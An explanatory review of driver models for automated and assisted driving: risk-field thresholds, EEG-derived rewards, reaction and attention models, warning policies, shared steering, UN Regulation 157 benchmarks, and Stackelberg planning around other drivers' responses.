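A model with a risk threshold can still use optimisation. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, simulated two drivers merging into one lane. Each simulated driver plans four seconds ahead by minimising a cost for deviating from the desired speed and for accelerating or braking. The driver makes a new plan only when the perceived risk exceeds the threshold, and the new plan must keep the risk within a limit. Engineers could get a similar effect in a reward function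 with a penalty that is zero below the threshold and steep above it. Satisficing differs from the lane-centre reward because further corrections below the threshold don't increase the car's reward.

The flat region can also cause trouble. In the 2020 simulations, the car did not fully return to its own lane after overtaking another car. It moved back only far enough to bring the risk below the threshold, because the empty overtaking lane had a very low cost. A human driver would know not to stay there even when nothing is coming.

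### One volunteer and seven scenarios

To find realistic parameter values, Kolekar and colleagues had a 25-year-old man drive a simulated track ten times normally and ten times after being told to drive faster. They searched for the values that best reproduced his steering, speed and position in the lane on part of the track. To model the faster drives, they kept the field the same and changed only the controller's parameters. The threshold rose from 3,000 to 5,200 and the desired speed from 78 to 94 km/h, and the car accelerated more aggressively. The simulated drives mostly stayed within the range of variation in the volunteer's own driving.

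The researchers then compared the model with published studies of other drivers in seven scenarios:

| Scenario | What the model did | What studies of drivers found |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | Slowed down and cut corners more in tighter bends | The same |
| Lane width | Drove faster and wandered more in wider lanes | The same |
| Car parked partly in the lane | Moved away and slowed down | The same |
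| Parked cars beside the lane | Moved away from cars on one side; slowed down with cars on both | The same pattern with water and grass beside the lane |
| Following a car | Kept a nearly constant time gap at different speeds | The same trend, but shorter gaps |
| Overtaking | Took more distance to pass a faster car | The same, but drivers return to their lane |
| Oncoming traffic | Moved away and slowed down | Drivers moved away; studies disagree on slowing |

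This one formula covers a wide range of behaviour, while many earlier driver models handled only one of these situations. However, the comparison covers only the direction of each effect, not how closely the model matches its size. Kolekar and colleagues also chose the published study for each comparison and did not test whether a rival model would do as well.

Some of the matches are less surprising than others. The researchers made the field's width depend on steering, and explain that the model would otherwise take all bends at the same speed. Corner-cutting likewise depends on the field being wider on the outside. The results for lane width and roadside objects are more impressive, because the formula has no term specific to either. They arise because the field extends beyond the car and covers ground that varies in danger.

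The seven scenarios therefore suggest that a risk threshold can reproduce many habits of unassisted drivers. They don't show that people compute anything like this total, or that drivers would accept a car that uses it.

### Risk on a test track

*A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) tested the formula against the risk people felt in a real car. Eight male Nissan test drivers each drove a Nissan Leaf around a test track for five laps and, on another day, rode in it for twelve laps while it drove itself. The track had bends, a van parked just outside the lane and two right-angled intersections. The drivers commented aloud during the automated laps and could take over at any time. The researchers counted a stretch of road as risky if a driver complained of danger or discomfort there, or took control.

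In manual driving, the model's predictions correlated moderately with how much the drivers steered (0.69) and slowed down (0.64). In automated driving, the higher the model's peak risk estimate for a stretch of road, the more often drivers found it risky. A curve fitted to these results matched them very well in bends (r² = 0.98) and less well beside the van (r² = 0.59).

The figure of 0.98 describes how well the curve fits averages. The researchers sorted the stretches into bands by estimated risk, averaged the eight drivers' responses within each band and fitted the curve to the results. The formula would do worse at predicting whether a particular driver will complain on a particular bend.

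The estimated risk was never high at the intersections, yet five of the eight drivers objected or took over there on laps in the lowest band. Kolekar and colleagues call this part of the experiment inconclusive, but the result is consistent with a known weakness of the model, which includes only physical objects. An intersection adds open road, which lowers the estimated risk, but people slow down there in case someone comes from the side. Kolekar suggests adding an artificial cost at intersections, which would help, but engineers would have to identify such places in advance.

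The parameters also changed a great deal. On the test track, the steepness p was 0.04, about six times its simulator value, and the outer widening constant k was 0.05 instead of 1.38. The researchers fitted the new values to a test driver's laps and used them for all eight participants. An engineer should therefore expect to refit the formula for a new setting.

The researchers also planned to use the experiment to compare six ways of driving the car, including the risk model, a recording of manual driving and a controller that followed the centreline. The car could not reproduce the intended paths and speeds accurately enough, so they dropped the comparison and did not analyse the questionnaires. The published study therefore doesn't show whether drivers prefer a car controlled by the risk field. Melman and colleagues had reported that such a car moved away from a parked vehicle in a human-like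 way, which is encouraging but is little evidence that drivers would accept it.

Ordinary drivers seem to object to some of what lane-centring systems do. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, 30 people drove a semi-automated Toyota Corolla and overruled the lane centring 3.1 times a minute. They might have tolerated a satisficing controller better, but the car did not have one for comparison.

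### Recent uses of risk fields

Some recent work uses the field to grade recorded traffic. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) gives every recorded frame a risk score based on the field and adds the risk from vehicles behind, which the original field leaves out. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) finds dangerous scenarios for testing by combining an extended field with an estimate of collision severity. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) applies the formula to people's risk ratings of automated driving.

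Putting a risk field into a planner is harder, because the planner must evaluate many possible paths several times a second. Kolekar's version did not run in real time. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) presents an open-source algorithm that is fast enough, and notes that planners can either minimise risk or keep it within a limit. But the algorithm estimates potential harm given uncertainty about how the traffic will move, which can differ from the risk the driver feels. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) reports that other kinds of risk field are already common in planning, and describes a planner that treats the risk from stationary objects as a hard constraint.

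This work makes it more practical to build a car that takes perceived risk into account. It doesn't address how drivers would change their behaviour in such a car.

### Support that grows with the driver's risk-taking

Kolekar and colleagues expected the model to predict some of those changes. Haptic guidance keeps the car in a channel, so the driver can be more certain of where it will go, which should narrow the field. In the example of the 3.5-metre lane, reducing σ from 0.52 to 0.40 metres would lower the field's value at the lane boundary by a factor of 50. The driver could then go faster before reaching the threshold, which would explain the speeding with continuous guidance in the 2017 experiment. Kolekar and colleagues offered this as a thought experiment and did not measure how guidance affects the field's width.

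If the idea is right, a car that learns from its driver could encourage faster and faster driving. Suppose the car starts with a threshold of 3,000 and updates it from the driver's behaviour with guidance on. The driver feels supported and speeds up. The car's software still uses the wide field of an unassisted driver, so it computes a higher risk and raises its estimate of the threshold towards 5,200, the value for the volunteer's faster drives. The car then supports faster driving, and the driver speeds up again.

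This is a version of the loop that Melman and colleagues described. They objected that a joint reward may not separate the driver's contribution from the car's, and the same objection applies to the risk formula. Its inputs are the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle, which are the same whether the driver or the car turned the wheel. A driver who has stopped steering can therefore get the same risk score as one who is fully engaged.

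Engineers could reduce the problem by estimating the threshold only from manual driving, and by recording the driver's force on the steering wheel separately from the car's. The effects of the assistance would then no longer feed into the estimate. Drivers could still take more risks, so the car would also need a rule for withholding support, such as the fading rule.

It is unclear how likely the full spiral is. Melman and colleagues describe it as a possibility and cite no experiment in which it happened. The guidance in the 2017 experiment did not learn, so it could not respond to faster driving with more support.

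### The evidence for symbiotic driving

The Delft group calls the combination of its three remedies "symbiotic driving". Melman and colleagues reported, without citing a study, that it performed better than cars with only a better reward or only better interaction. No published experiment appears to have made the comparison. In a thesis published more than a year after the 2020 proposal, Kolekar still listed haptic guidance as a possible application of the risk model.

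The closest published evidence comes from haptic systems with other driver models. Rios Lazcano, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-based Haptic Shared Steering System*, built a model of the driver into steering assistance and tested it with 19 people in a simulator. The drivers had fewer conflicts with it than with a commercial lane-keeping system. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* covers many systems and similarly concludes that including a driver model helps reduce conflicts at the steering wheel. Most of the evaluations it covers took place in simulators.

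These results support one part of the proposal, since drivers who fight the steering less are less likely to switch it off. They don't show whether drivers misuse the system. Someone who rarely disagrees with the car may be well supported or may have stopped paying attention, and counting conflicts doesn't distinguish the two. Some experiments of this kind also can't detect speeding. *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering* describes a controller that adjusts its support to the driver's behaviour as visibility changes, but the controller is designed for driving at constant speed.

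In a convincing test, the same people would use four versions of a car: one with the driver-like reward, one with the improved haptic interaction, one with both and one with neither. They would choose their speed, and researchers would measure their attention over several weeks.

### Taking the reward from the driver's brain

A risk formula covers only the dangers its designers thought to include, as the intersections showed. Another approach is to measure people's responses and train a model to predict them, but it is hard to find a response that reliably indicates what the designers want to measure. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022), passengers' pupil size followed their perceived risk in the most critical events. Their heart rate rose when other vehicles merged or braked, but not in proportion to how critical the event was.

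In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They looked for the P3, a peak that appears roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected and tends to grow with mental effort. Earlier researchers had trained robots with a related signal that occurs when a person notices an error, but those systems needed live EEG recordings, and the signal came only after the mistake.

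The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or too little engagement with the task. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and followed a car that braked unexpectedly every few seconds. In some sessions they controlled the pedals, and in others software accelerated and braked while they only steered. The P3 was much larger when they had to brake, and people whose P3 peaked later also tended to brake later.

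Zhuang and colleagues turned the signal into a reward in three stages. They first divided the braking events into strong and weak responses, setting the boundary at 1.7 microvolts so that each group held half the events. They then trained a small neural network to predict an event's group from images of the road. It was right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Finally, they subtracted the network's predicted probability of a strong response from the car's reward at every time step.

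If the network predicts a 90% probability of a strong response to a scene, for example, the car loses 0.9 points at that step. It also loses 100 points for a collision and a small amount for standing still, and it gains points for keeping a suitable gap. The car can thus learn to avoid situations that lead up to sudden braking, without anyone wearing electrodes while it trains or drives.

The researchers trained cars by reinforcement learning in a simulator and tested them in simulated towns they had not trained in. One task was emergency braking behind another car, and the other was a left turn across traffic. The driving score, with a maximum of 100, combines how much of the route the car completed with a penalty for collisions:

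| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward learned from human preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Reward with predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-based reward had the highest average in both tasks, with a large advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning in emergency braking. The comparison with a reward learned from human preferences is closer to a test of the signal itself, because the researchers used both rewards under identical training conditions. Three people provided the preferences by comparing 2,000 pairs of short driving clips, which took about ten hours. The brain-based reward's advantage over the preference-based one is 13 points in one task and 8 in the other, which is small relative to the variation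 between runs. Zhuang and colleagues trained only five models and report no significance test for these differences.

It is also debatable whether the car has learned to avoid perceived risk, because a strong P3 can reflect surprise, effort or the need to act, none of which is quite the same thing. The network works only for the kind of scenario it was trained on. Because the reward penalises even a small predicted response, the car can always increase its reward by lowering that response further. A satisficing version would ignore responses below some level that drivers find acceptable.

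The simulated cars had no one on board, so the experiment could not show whether people would adapt to them. The EEG recordings are weak evidence that adaptation would matter. People responded less strongly to the same kind of braking when software controlled the pedals, perhaps simply because they no longer had to brake. Either way, a network given only the view of the road, and not who is driving, will miss part of how assistance changes the driver.

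## Driver assistance designed for inattentive and slow drivers

A car that shares the driving with a person has to estimate what that person has noticed and how soon they will act.

Small delays in braking matter at motorway speeds. A car moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 30 metres before braking if the driver takes one second to react, and 60 metres if the driver takes two. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres, so the car needs 105 metres to stop in the first case and 135 in the second. If a lorry is standing just over 105 metres away, the quicker driver stops in time and the slower one hits it at about 68 km/h.

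### Modelling reaction and attention

The simplest model of a slow driver uses a fixed delay, such as one second, so the simulated driver responds to the road as it was a second ago. This model has only one parameter, but real delays depend on how urgent the situation is and where the driver was looking. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) adds that real traffic conflicts often have no clear starting point from which to measure the delay.

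Evidence accumulation models address both problems. The driver gradually gathers evidence that a response is necessary, and acts when the total reaches a boundary:

change in evidence = drift × time step + random noise

The drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up. For braking, researchers often base it on looming, which is how fast the image of the car ahead grows in the driver's eye. Other versions use surprise, meaning how far another road user's behaviour departs from what the driver expected.

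Suppose that, without noise, a driver brakes after collecting one unit of evidence. If the car ahead slows gently, evidence arrives at half a unit per second and the driver responds after two seconds. If it brakes hard, evidence arrives at one unit per second and the driver responds after one second. Now suppose the driver looks at a phone for the first 1.5 seconds of the hard braking, and evidence counts for only a fifth of its normal value during that time. The driver has 0.3 units on looking up and needs another 0.7 seconds to collect the rest, so the response takes 2.2 seconds. At 30 m/s, the extra 1.2 seconds adds 36 metres to the distance travelled before the driver brakes.

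*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. In one of them, counting looming at a reduced weight during glances away from the road improved the model's fit to real crashes and near-crashes. Accumulation models outperformed models with fixed delays or thresholds in several comparisons, but they did not always perform best. One predicted braking times less well than an ordinary statistical regression, and an early version braked too soon behind stationary cars.

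Most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled data across drivers, so they offer little help in fitting a model to one particularly slow person. Of the 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review. Bontje and colleagues excluded studies of drivers taking over from automation, so the results mostly concern people driving manually.

To use a model like this on the road, a car needs to know what its driver has seen. *MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that estimates attended awareness, meaning the parts of a scene that a person has looked at recently and is probably still aware of. From a video of the road and a rough measurement of the person's gaze, the network produces a map with a value for each point in the scene. Training pushes the values towards 1 where the person is looking and makes them fade once the gaze moves on.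 If awareness faded by 10% per frame at five frames a second, the value for a cyclist would fall from 1 to 0.35 in the two seconds after the driver looked away.

Nobody can measure awareness directly, so the researchers had observers watch the recorded gaze and judge how aware the person was of particular places. The network therefore learned to reproduce the observers' opinions. The gaze recordings came from 23 people who watched driving videos in a laboratory with their heads in a chin rest. The method also focuses on what people look at directly, although people can notice things in their peripheral vision.

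Driver monitoring in general depends on similar assumptions. The 2021 review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* notes that designers assume their systems can detect changes in gaze and driving and link them to the driver's state. Gaze may not reveal that state, since a driver can look straight at a brake light while thinking about something else.

Steering models add a preview point, the place the driver steers towards. If the point is 20 metres ahead and one metre to the left, a driver whose car is parallel to the road aims about 2.9 degrees to the left. To simulate the driver's steering, the models delay that angle by the driver's reaction time and smooth it to imitate the muscles.

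### Learning when to warn a distracted driver

A warning can bring a distracted driver's eyes back to the road, but too many warnings annoy people, who learn to ignore them. Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues built *HMIway-env*, a simulator in which a car can learn this trade-off. It extends an existing highway simulator with a driver who can become distracted and may not respond to alerts. Engineers can set each simulated driver's caution, tendency to become distracted and willingness to accept help.

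At each time step, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability β, and a distracted driver becomes attentive with probability α. An accepted alert changes both probabilities for a fixed number of steps:

- probability of becoming distracted = β − γ, but never below 0
- probability of becoming attentive = α + γ, but never above 1

γ measures how strongly alerts influence the driver. While distracted, the driver repeats their last action, so a driver who was accelerating keeps accelerating.

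The state includes the positions and speeds of nearby cars, as well as the driver's condition. The available actions are to speed up, slow down, keep the same speed or change lane, and to issue an alert or stay silent. The researchers trained a single policy to choose both the driver's actions and the car's alerts. Its reward has terms for:

- driving: penalties for collisions and lane changes, and points for speed, for using the right-hand lane and for merging at a suitable speed
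- distraction: a penalty whenever the driver is distracted
- silence: points for not issuing an alert when the driver was already attentive
- successful alerts: points when an alert coincides with a distracted driver becoming attentive.

The researchers compared two kinds of driver. Driver 1 was less cautious than Driver 2 and barely influenced by alerts (γ = 0.1), while Driver 2 was fully receptive to them (γ = 1). Both had β = 0.4 and α = 0.6, which would leave them distracted 40% of the time without alerts. Across three settings of the reward for silence, Driver 1 lost between 316 and 349 points to distraction, and Driver 2 lost between 39 and 98.

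Much of this difference follows from the formulas. If alerts were permanently in effect, Driver 1 would still be distracted 30% of the time, while Driver 2 would never be distracted. The experiment shows that the policy learned to use alerts that were assumed to work. The experiment had no condition without alerts, and the two drivers differed in caution as well as receptiveness, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

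The simulation also produced something like undesirable adaptation. Driver 2's shortest time to collision with the car ahead was about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 for Driver 1. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the driver and car together can follow more closely when the driver responds to alerts. The reward penalises crashes but does not separately penalise a small gap, so the policy can offset the benefit of improved attention by following more closely.

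The researchers showed 500 people short videos of simulated cars and asked how safe, risky and distracted the driving looked. People generally rated the most distracted settings worst, but they rated one video of a cautious, mildly distracted driver among the riskiest because of a single lane change. Such ratings help make simulated people realistic, but no real driver used the learned alerts, so the ratings can't show whether a driver would heed an alert, or still heed it after a month.

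### Steering with the driver in an emergency

An alert comes too late when an obstacle appears a second ahead. In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a car to take over part of the steering in such cases while leaving as much of it as possible to the driver.

Their safety measure comes from reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which no steering or braking can prevent a collision. Each state of the car has a value V, which is positive if a collision is unavoidable. A negative V means at least one sequence of actions avoids the obstacle, and a more negative V means a wider margin. The researchers estimated these values from more than 300 recorded manoeuvres by four drivers, which they expanded to 31 million samples.

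The same values provide a measure of the driver. If the best available action has a value of −10 and the driver's action has a value of −7, the driver scores 7/10 = 0.7 for what the researchers call collision avoidance insight. A second score, for avoidance "ability", actually depends only on V, so it describes the danger the car is in more than the driver's skill. After rescaling both scores to lie between 0 and 1, the car's share of the steering is

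share = (1 − insight) × (1 − ability), subject to a minimum.

With a rescaled insight of 0.8 and ability of 0.5, the car gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the steering. If insight drops to 0.2, the car's share rises to 40%. If the driver then steers the front wheels by 2 degrees and the car's policy chooses 10, the wheels turn by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 degrees.

The car cannot practise thousands of near-collisions with a real person, so it trains with a simulated driver. This driver steers towards the edge of an imaginary ellipse slightly larger than the obstacle, then towards a preview point on the original path. The model includes a reaction delay, a muscle response and random error. The researchers fitted it separately to each of the four drivers. During training, the simulated driver's insight varied randomly between 0.2 and 0.9 to represent different levels of alertness.

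The car's state consists of its position, heading and motion, the safety value V, the two driver scores, the car's current share, and the steering and pedal inputs. Its only action is a steering angle. The reward combines four terms:

- Safety: a penalty that grows exponentially as V approaches the point of no return.
- Agreement: −k × share × (car's steering − driver's steering)², where k is a constant.
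- Smoothness: a penalty for abrupt changes in the car's steering.
- Outcome: a large penalty if a collision becomes unavoidable, and otherwise a score for progress along the road.

The agreement term is multiplied by the car's share of control, so the penalty for disagreement is largest when the driver is responding badly and the car has the most control. This makes sense as a measure of how much the driver feels the conflict, but it also pushes the car towards copying a driver who may not be reacting. The safety term has to be strong enough to outweigh this effect.

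Zhao and colleagues compared their method in simulation with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a version that uses a risk map around the obstacle:

| Driver's insight | Method | Collisions avoided (%) | Forward distance (m) | Steering disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Ordinary | 83.7 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| 0.3 | Risk map | 89.2 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | Reachability | 93.4 | 77.8 | 74.6 |
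| 0.7 | Ordinary | 100 | 106.5 | 24.1 |
| 0.7 | Risk map | 100 | 108.4 | 26.3 |
| 0.7 | Reachability | 100 | 109.5 | 17.9 |

With a driver who responded poorly, the new method avoided more collisions but did not reduce disagreement. With a better driver, all three methods avoided every collision, and the new one produced the least disagreement. These gains are useful, but they come from the reachability measure. The researchers did not test a car trained without the driver model, so the experiment can't show how much the model contributed.

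Real people drove the test car on a closed road. An obstacle appeared 15 metres ahead while the car was travelling at 45 km/h, and a driver took evasive action. In a more extreme version with two drivers, the car avoided any contact with the new method but scraped its side once with the comparison method. For the comparison runs in the main test, however, the researchers replayed driver inputs matched to those made with the new method, so the driver could not respond to the comparison car. The study had too few drivers, and the emergencies were too brief, to measure how drivers adapt.

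It also tested a fairly narrow range of delays, up to 0.75 seconds in simulation. At that delay, the vehicle no longer followed its original path and braked hard. Since the car's policy only steers, the braking must have come from the simulated driver. A distracted person may take much longer to act, and may not brake at all.

### The attentive driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators instead use reaction models as benchmarks. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways under limited conditions, and its attentive-driver performance model represents the person the car replaces. Markkula and Dogar class this model as a benchmark outside the robot's own algorithm. The car is not rewarded for resembling the model driver and does not use the model to choose actions.

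The regulation sets a standard of what a "competent and careful" human driver could achieve, which can be calculated with either a reaction-time model or the Fuzzy Safety Model. In the reaction-time model, the driver brakes after a delay once a measure of danger, such as the time to collision, crosses a threshold. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a European Commission publication, the models separate preventable from unpreventable situations in three types of motorway event. The automated car must avoid any crash that the model driver would have avoided.

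The choice of delay therefore affects how demanding the standard is. Suppose a slower car cuts in 15 metres ahead, and the car behind is closing the gap at 10 m/s. A model driver with a one-second delay uses up 10 metres before braking. Braking at 7 m/s² would take another 7.1 metres, but only 5 remain, so the crash counts as unpreventable. With a half-second delay, the model driver stops closing the gap with almost three metres left, so the automated car would have to avoid the crash too.

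*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) applied both models to 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three of the events. The other reacted substantially earlier than people do. The test was somewhat unfavourable to the models, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the human driver avoided crashing. Still, it shows that a plausible reaction model can react either later or earlier than real drivers, which matters just as much when engineers use such a model to train a car.

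### What drivers did with attention reminders

None of these models describes how a driver's attention changes over weeks of using assistance. UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, state that the better the system is, the more likely drivers are to supervise it less over time. Manufacturers try to counter this with attention reminders.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied these reminders in ordinary driving. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) analysed a month of driving by 14 people who had borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 and had never used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot checked for attention by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed an icon, a message and a flashing blue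 light. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on:

| Week | Initial reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
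| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned to avoid the more serious warnings. Escalated reminders fell by 64% and lockouts almost disappeared, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Over the same weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%.

What people did around the initial reminders suggests that they had not become more attentive. Comparing week 4 with week 1, in the period from ten seconds before a reminder to ten seconds after it:

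- the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points
- the share of time looking away from the road, other than at the car's display, rose by 9 points
- the share of time spent on activities unrelated to driving also rose by 9 points.

After a reminder ended, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about 1.1 seconds sooner than in week 1, having learned what the sensor required. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that if a system trains drivers to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," they will do exactly that.

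The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the initial reminders for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough to prevent the reminder. Drivers could end a reminder by turning a dial on the steering wheel or nudging the wheel with a knee. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before an initial reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards.

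Mueller and colleagues did not analyse attention over whole trips, and about a third of the initial reminders had no usable gaze data. Their study shows that fewer serious warnings are not proof of better attention. It does not show that reminders are useless, because it had no comparison group without them, and drivers might have become even less attentive if they had received none.

The Volvo trial by Reagan and colleagues supports this. Group B became much more distracted with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, yet its drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time. Group C had the software with the most urgent reminders and was the most distracted of the three groups, though the groups also differed in other ways.

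Cameras that track the driver's eyes address some weaknesses of steering sensors, but there is less evidence about their effect over time. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* surveyed 3,475 owners, and 87% said they kept the camera system on for most or all of their driving. This is good evidence that people will accept a camera, but it doesn't show where they look. In the simulator study by Nkusi and colleagues, which also used a gaze monitor, drivers looked away from the road about as much in later sessions as in earlier ones.

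Another approach is to give drivers more to do. Some cars let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the assistance off, which resembles the shared control that the Delft group recommends. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40–48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free in unnerving conditions. This result also comes from a survey, and the people who bought those cars may already have been more careful drivers.

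### Rewarding measured attention

An engineer might still want to include the driver's attention in the car's reward, so that the car learns to keep the driver involved. In the Tesla results, whether the car's score improves depends on which reminders the reward counts. If the car loses 10 points for every escalated reminder, its score per 1,000 miles improves from −42 in week 1 to −15 in week 4. If it also loses one point for every initial reminder, its score worsens from −304 to −346. Under the first reward, the month would count as a success, although drivers were taking their hands off the wheel more often.

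A learning car could make this worse. Under the first reward, it could raise its score by giving gentle reminders more often, so that drivers nudged the wheel before the warnings escalated. HMIway-env's bonus for successful alerts carries a similar risk. If the bonus is too large compared with the penalty for distraction and the points for silence, the car scores higher with a driver who repeatedly loses and regains attention than with one who pays attention throughout.

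The HMIway-env driver model is also static, because alerts work equally well however many the driver has already had. Real drivers went back to hands-free driving sooner as the weeks passed. The simulated driver's γ, or the number of steps for which an alert works, would have to shrink with experience to represent this. A car trained with such a driver might learn to save its alerts for situations that matter.

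Practice also makes a driver's prompt response to a reminder weaker evidence of attention. Suppose the car starts with even odds that its driver is attentive, and that an attentive driver responds within three seconds 95% of the time. If a distracted newcomer does so 50% of the time, a prompt response raises the probability of attention to 66%. If a distracted but practised driver does so 90% of the time, the same response raises it to only 51%. A car that keeps using the newcomer's figures will overestimate the probability that a practised multitasker is attentive.

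Engineers could reduce the problem by combining signals that are harder to satisfy together, such as gaze, steering and how quickly the driver responds to real changes in traffic. They would also need to re-estimate what those signals mean as the driver gains experience. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders could account for how often a driver has already triggered them and what the driver did afterwards, and that they might work better if they started earlier and escalated faster. Both ideas are plausible, but the study tested neither, and its drivers needed only about a week to learn the timing of the reminders in their cars.

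## A car that plans around another driver's likely response

A car also changes the behaviour of people outside it. When it starts to move into the next lane, a driver there may brake, speed up or change lanes. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) built this response into a self-driving car's planner. For each manoeuvre it considers, the planner predicts how the other driver would respond, then chooses the one with the best outcome for the car.

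### Learning what a driver values

The planner needs the other driver's reward function, but drivers can't write theirs down. The researchers estimated one with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour.

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the method in full, writes the driver's reward as a weighted sum:

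r_H = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₅φ₅

Each φ is a feature, a number calculated from the cars' positions and movements. The five features are closeness to the edge of the road, position in the lane, the squared difference from the speed limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. Engineers choose the features, and the algorithm finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable under the noisily rational model.

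Suppose a driver behind a lorry can stay behind it at 2 m/s below the speed limit or overtake through a tight gap. Staying loses 4w points, because the feature squares the difference in speed, and overtaking loses 2 points for closeness. If the driver overtakes eight times out of ten, the best-fitting w is 0.85. The planner can then use this weight in new situations. For example, if the lorry is only 1 m/s below the limit, the planner predicts a 24% chance that the driver will overtake.

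The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The planner used that person's weights for every driver. Sadigh acknowledges that some drivers are more aggressive than this model predicts, and that a driver may behave differently when distracted.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) used recordings of real highway traffic instead. A separate reward function for each driver reproduced that driver's behaviour better than one shared function. Accuracy also depended on predicting how surrounding cars would slow down in response to the driver, which supports the central idea of the 2016 planner.

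### One optimisation inside another

The planner solves two problems, one nested inside the other:

- u_H*(u_R) = the driver's actions u_H that maximise R_H(x, u_R, u_H)
- u_R* = the car's actions u_R that maximise R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the current state, u_R and u_H are short sequences of steering and acceleration for the car and the driver, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards over that period. The first line gives the driver's best response to a particular plan by the car. The second gives the plan that earns the car the highest reward once the driver has responded.

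Imagine that the car needs to enter a lane where a driver is approaching from slightly behind. In each cell below, the first number is the car's reward and the second is the driver's:

| | Driver keeps speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | −100, −100 | 10, −3 |
| Car waits | 4, 0 | 4, −3 |

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle assumes that the driver will keep the same speed whatever the car does. It therefore predicts that merging would cause a crash, so the car waits and scores 4. The nested planner works out the driver's response to each option. If the car merges, the driver will brake (−3) rather than crash (−100), and the car will score 10. Waiting would score only 4, because the driver would keep going, so the car merges.

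A real car has too many possible movements to list in a table. The planner instead starts with one plan and improves it in small steps, for which it must know how the driver's best response changes when the plan changes. Sadigh derives this rate from the driver's reward:

rate = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

For example, suppose the driver's reward is −(v_H − 30)² − (v_H − v_R)², where v_H is the driver's speed and v_R is the speed of the car in front. The driver wants to travel at 30 m/s but also to match the car's speed, so the best response is halfway between 30 m/s and v_R. The formula gives −(−4)⁻¹ × 2 = 0.5, so if the car slows by 2 m/s, the driver slows by 1 m/s.

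### Why the car moves first

In game theory, this arrangement is a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. The leader commits to an action, and the follower chooses the best reply. The planner treats the car as the leader and assumes that the driver responds to the car's plan without trying to influence it.

Sadigh makes this assumption to avoid the full two-player game, which is intractable and a poor model of everyday decisions. The game can also have several equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side would gain by changing its own action alone. In the merging example, one equilibrium is that the car merges and the driver brakes, and the other is that the car waits and the driver keeps going. Solving the full game would not determine which one will occur.

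The leader-follower assumption selects the first outcome, which is better for the car. If the driver led instead and committed to keeping speed, the car's best reply would be to wait. The assumption makes the calculation manageable, but it also gives the car priority when both want to go first.

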